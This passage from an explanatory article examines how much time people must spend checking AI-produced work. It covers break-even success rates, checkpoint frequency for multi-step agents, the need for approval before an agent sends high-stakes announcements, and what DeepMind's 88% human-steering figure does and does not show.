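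This measures finished quality, not checking time, but it affects how long a person can spend checking and still save time. Suppose a project takes her 20 hours by hand, and she does it herself whenever the AI's version isn't good enough. By the logic of OpenAI's calculation, trying AI first saves time only if the success rate is higher than the review time divided by 20 hours. At a 2.5% success rate, she has to review the AI's version in under half an hour. At 41.3%, she can spend up to about eight hours. Many projects that weren't worth giving to AI in 2025 are therefore worth trying now, but she still has to review every one, because nearly six in ten fall short and she doesn't know which.

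More reliable models also need fewer interruptions. Liang considers an agent working through a long series of steps, with a person who checks its work whenever the chance that everything is still correct falls to about 80%. If each step is right 99% of the time, the person has to check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a 1,000-step task. At 99.9%, the person checks every 223 steps, or four or five times.

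That is a large saving, but it disappears if she then gives the agent a task ten times as long. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent reduced human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units. Part of that reduction came from Liang's assumption that the better agent's work takes less effort to check.

Communicators already tend to use AI to produce more, so if better models shortened checking, some of the time saved would probably go into checking extra texts. A department whose checkers are already at their limit might then get no relief.

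As models improve, people are also more tempted to let AI act by itself. A communicator can correct a draft before she publishes it, but if an agent emails a wrong figure to 300 journalists, reviewing the email the next morning is too late. Nolla can review prescriptions after the fact partly because mild acne is a low-risk condition. If an announcement could move a share price, a person would have to approve it before the agent sent it, however rarely the agent made mistakes.

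Google DeepMind's experience suggests that people stay involved even where AI produces most of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure is a share of changes rather than working time, so a person who typed one sentence of guidance may count the same as one who spent a day rewriting the code. Steering also includes giving instructions as well as checking results. The other 12% of changes may also have been reviewed by people before release.

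So the 88% is compatible with a small or large verification tax, and the Remote Labor Index doesn't count checking time. Better models will very probably reduce repairs, and checking an occasional sample of routine internal texts may then be enough. Better models are much less likely to remove the need to check a public statement that a named executive has to defend.
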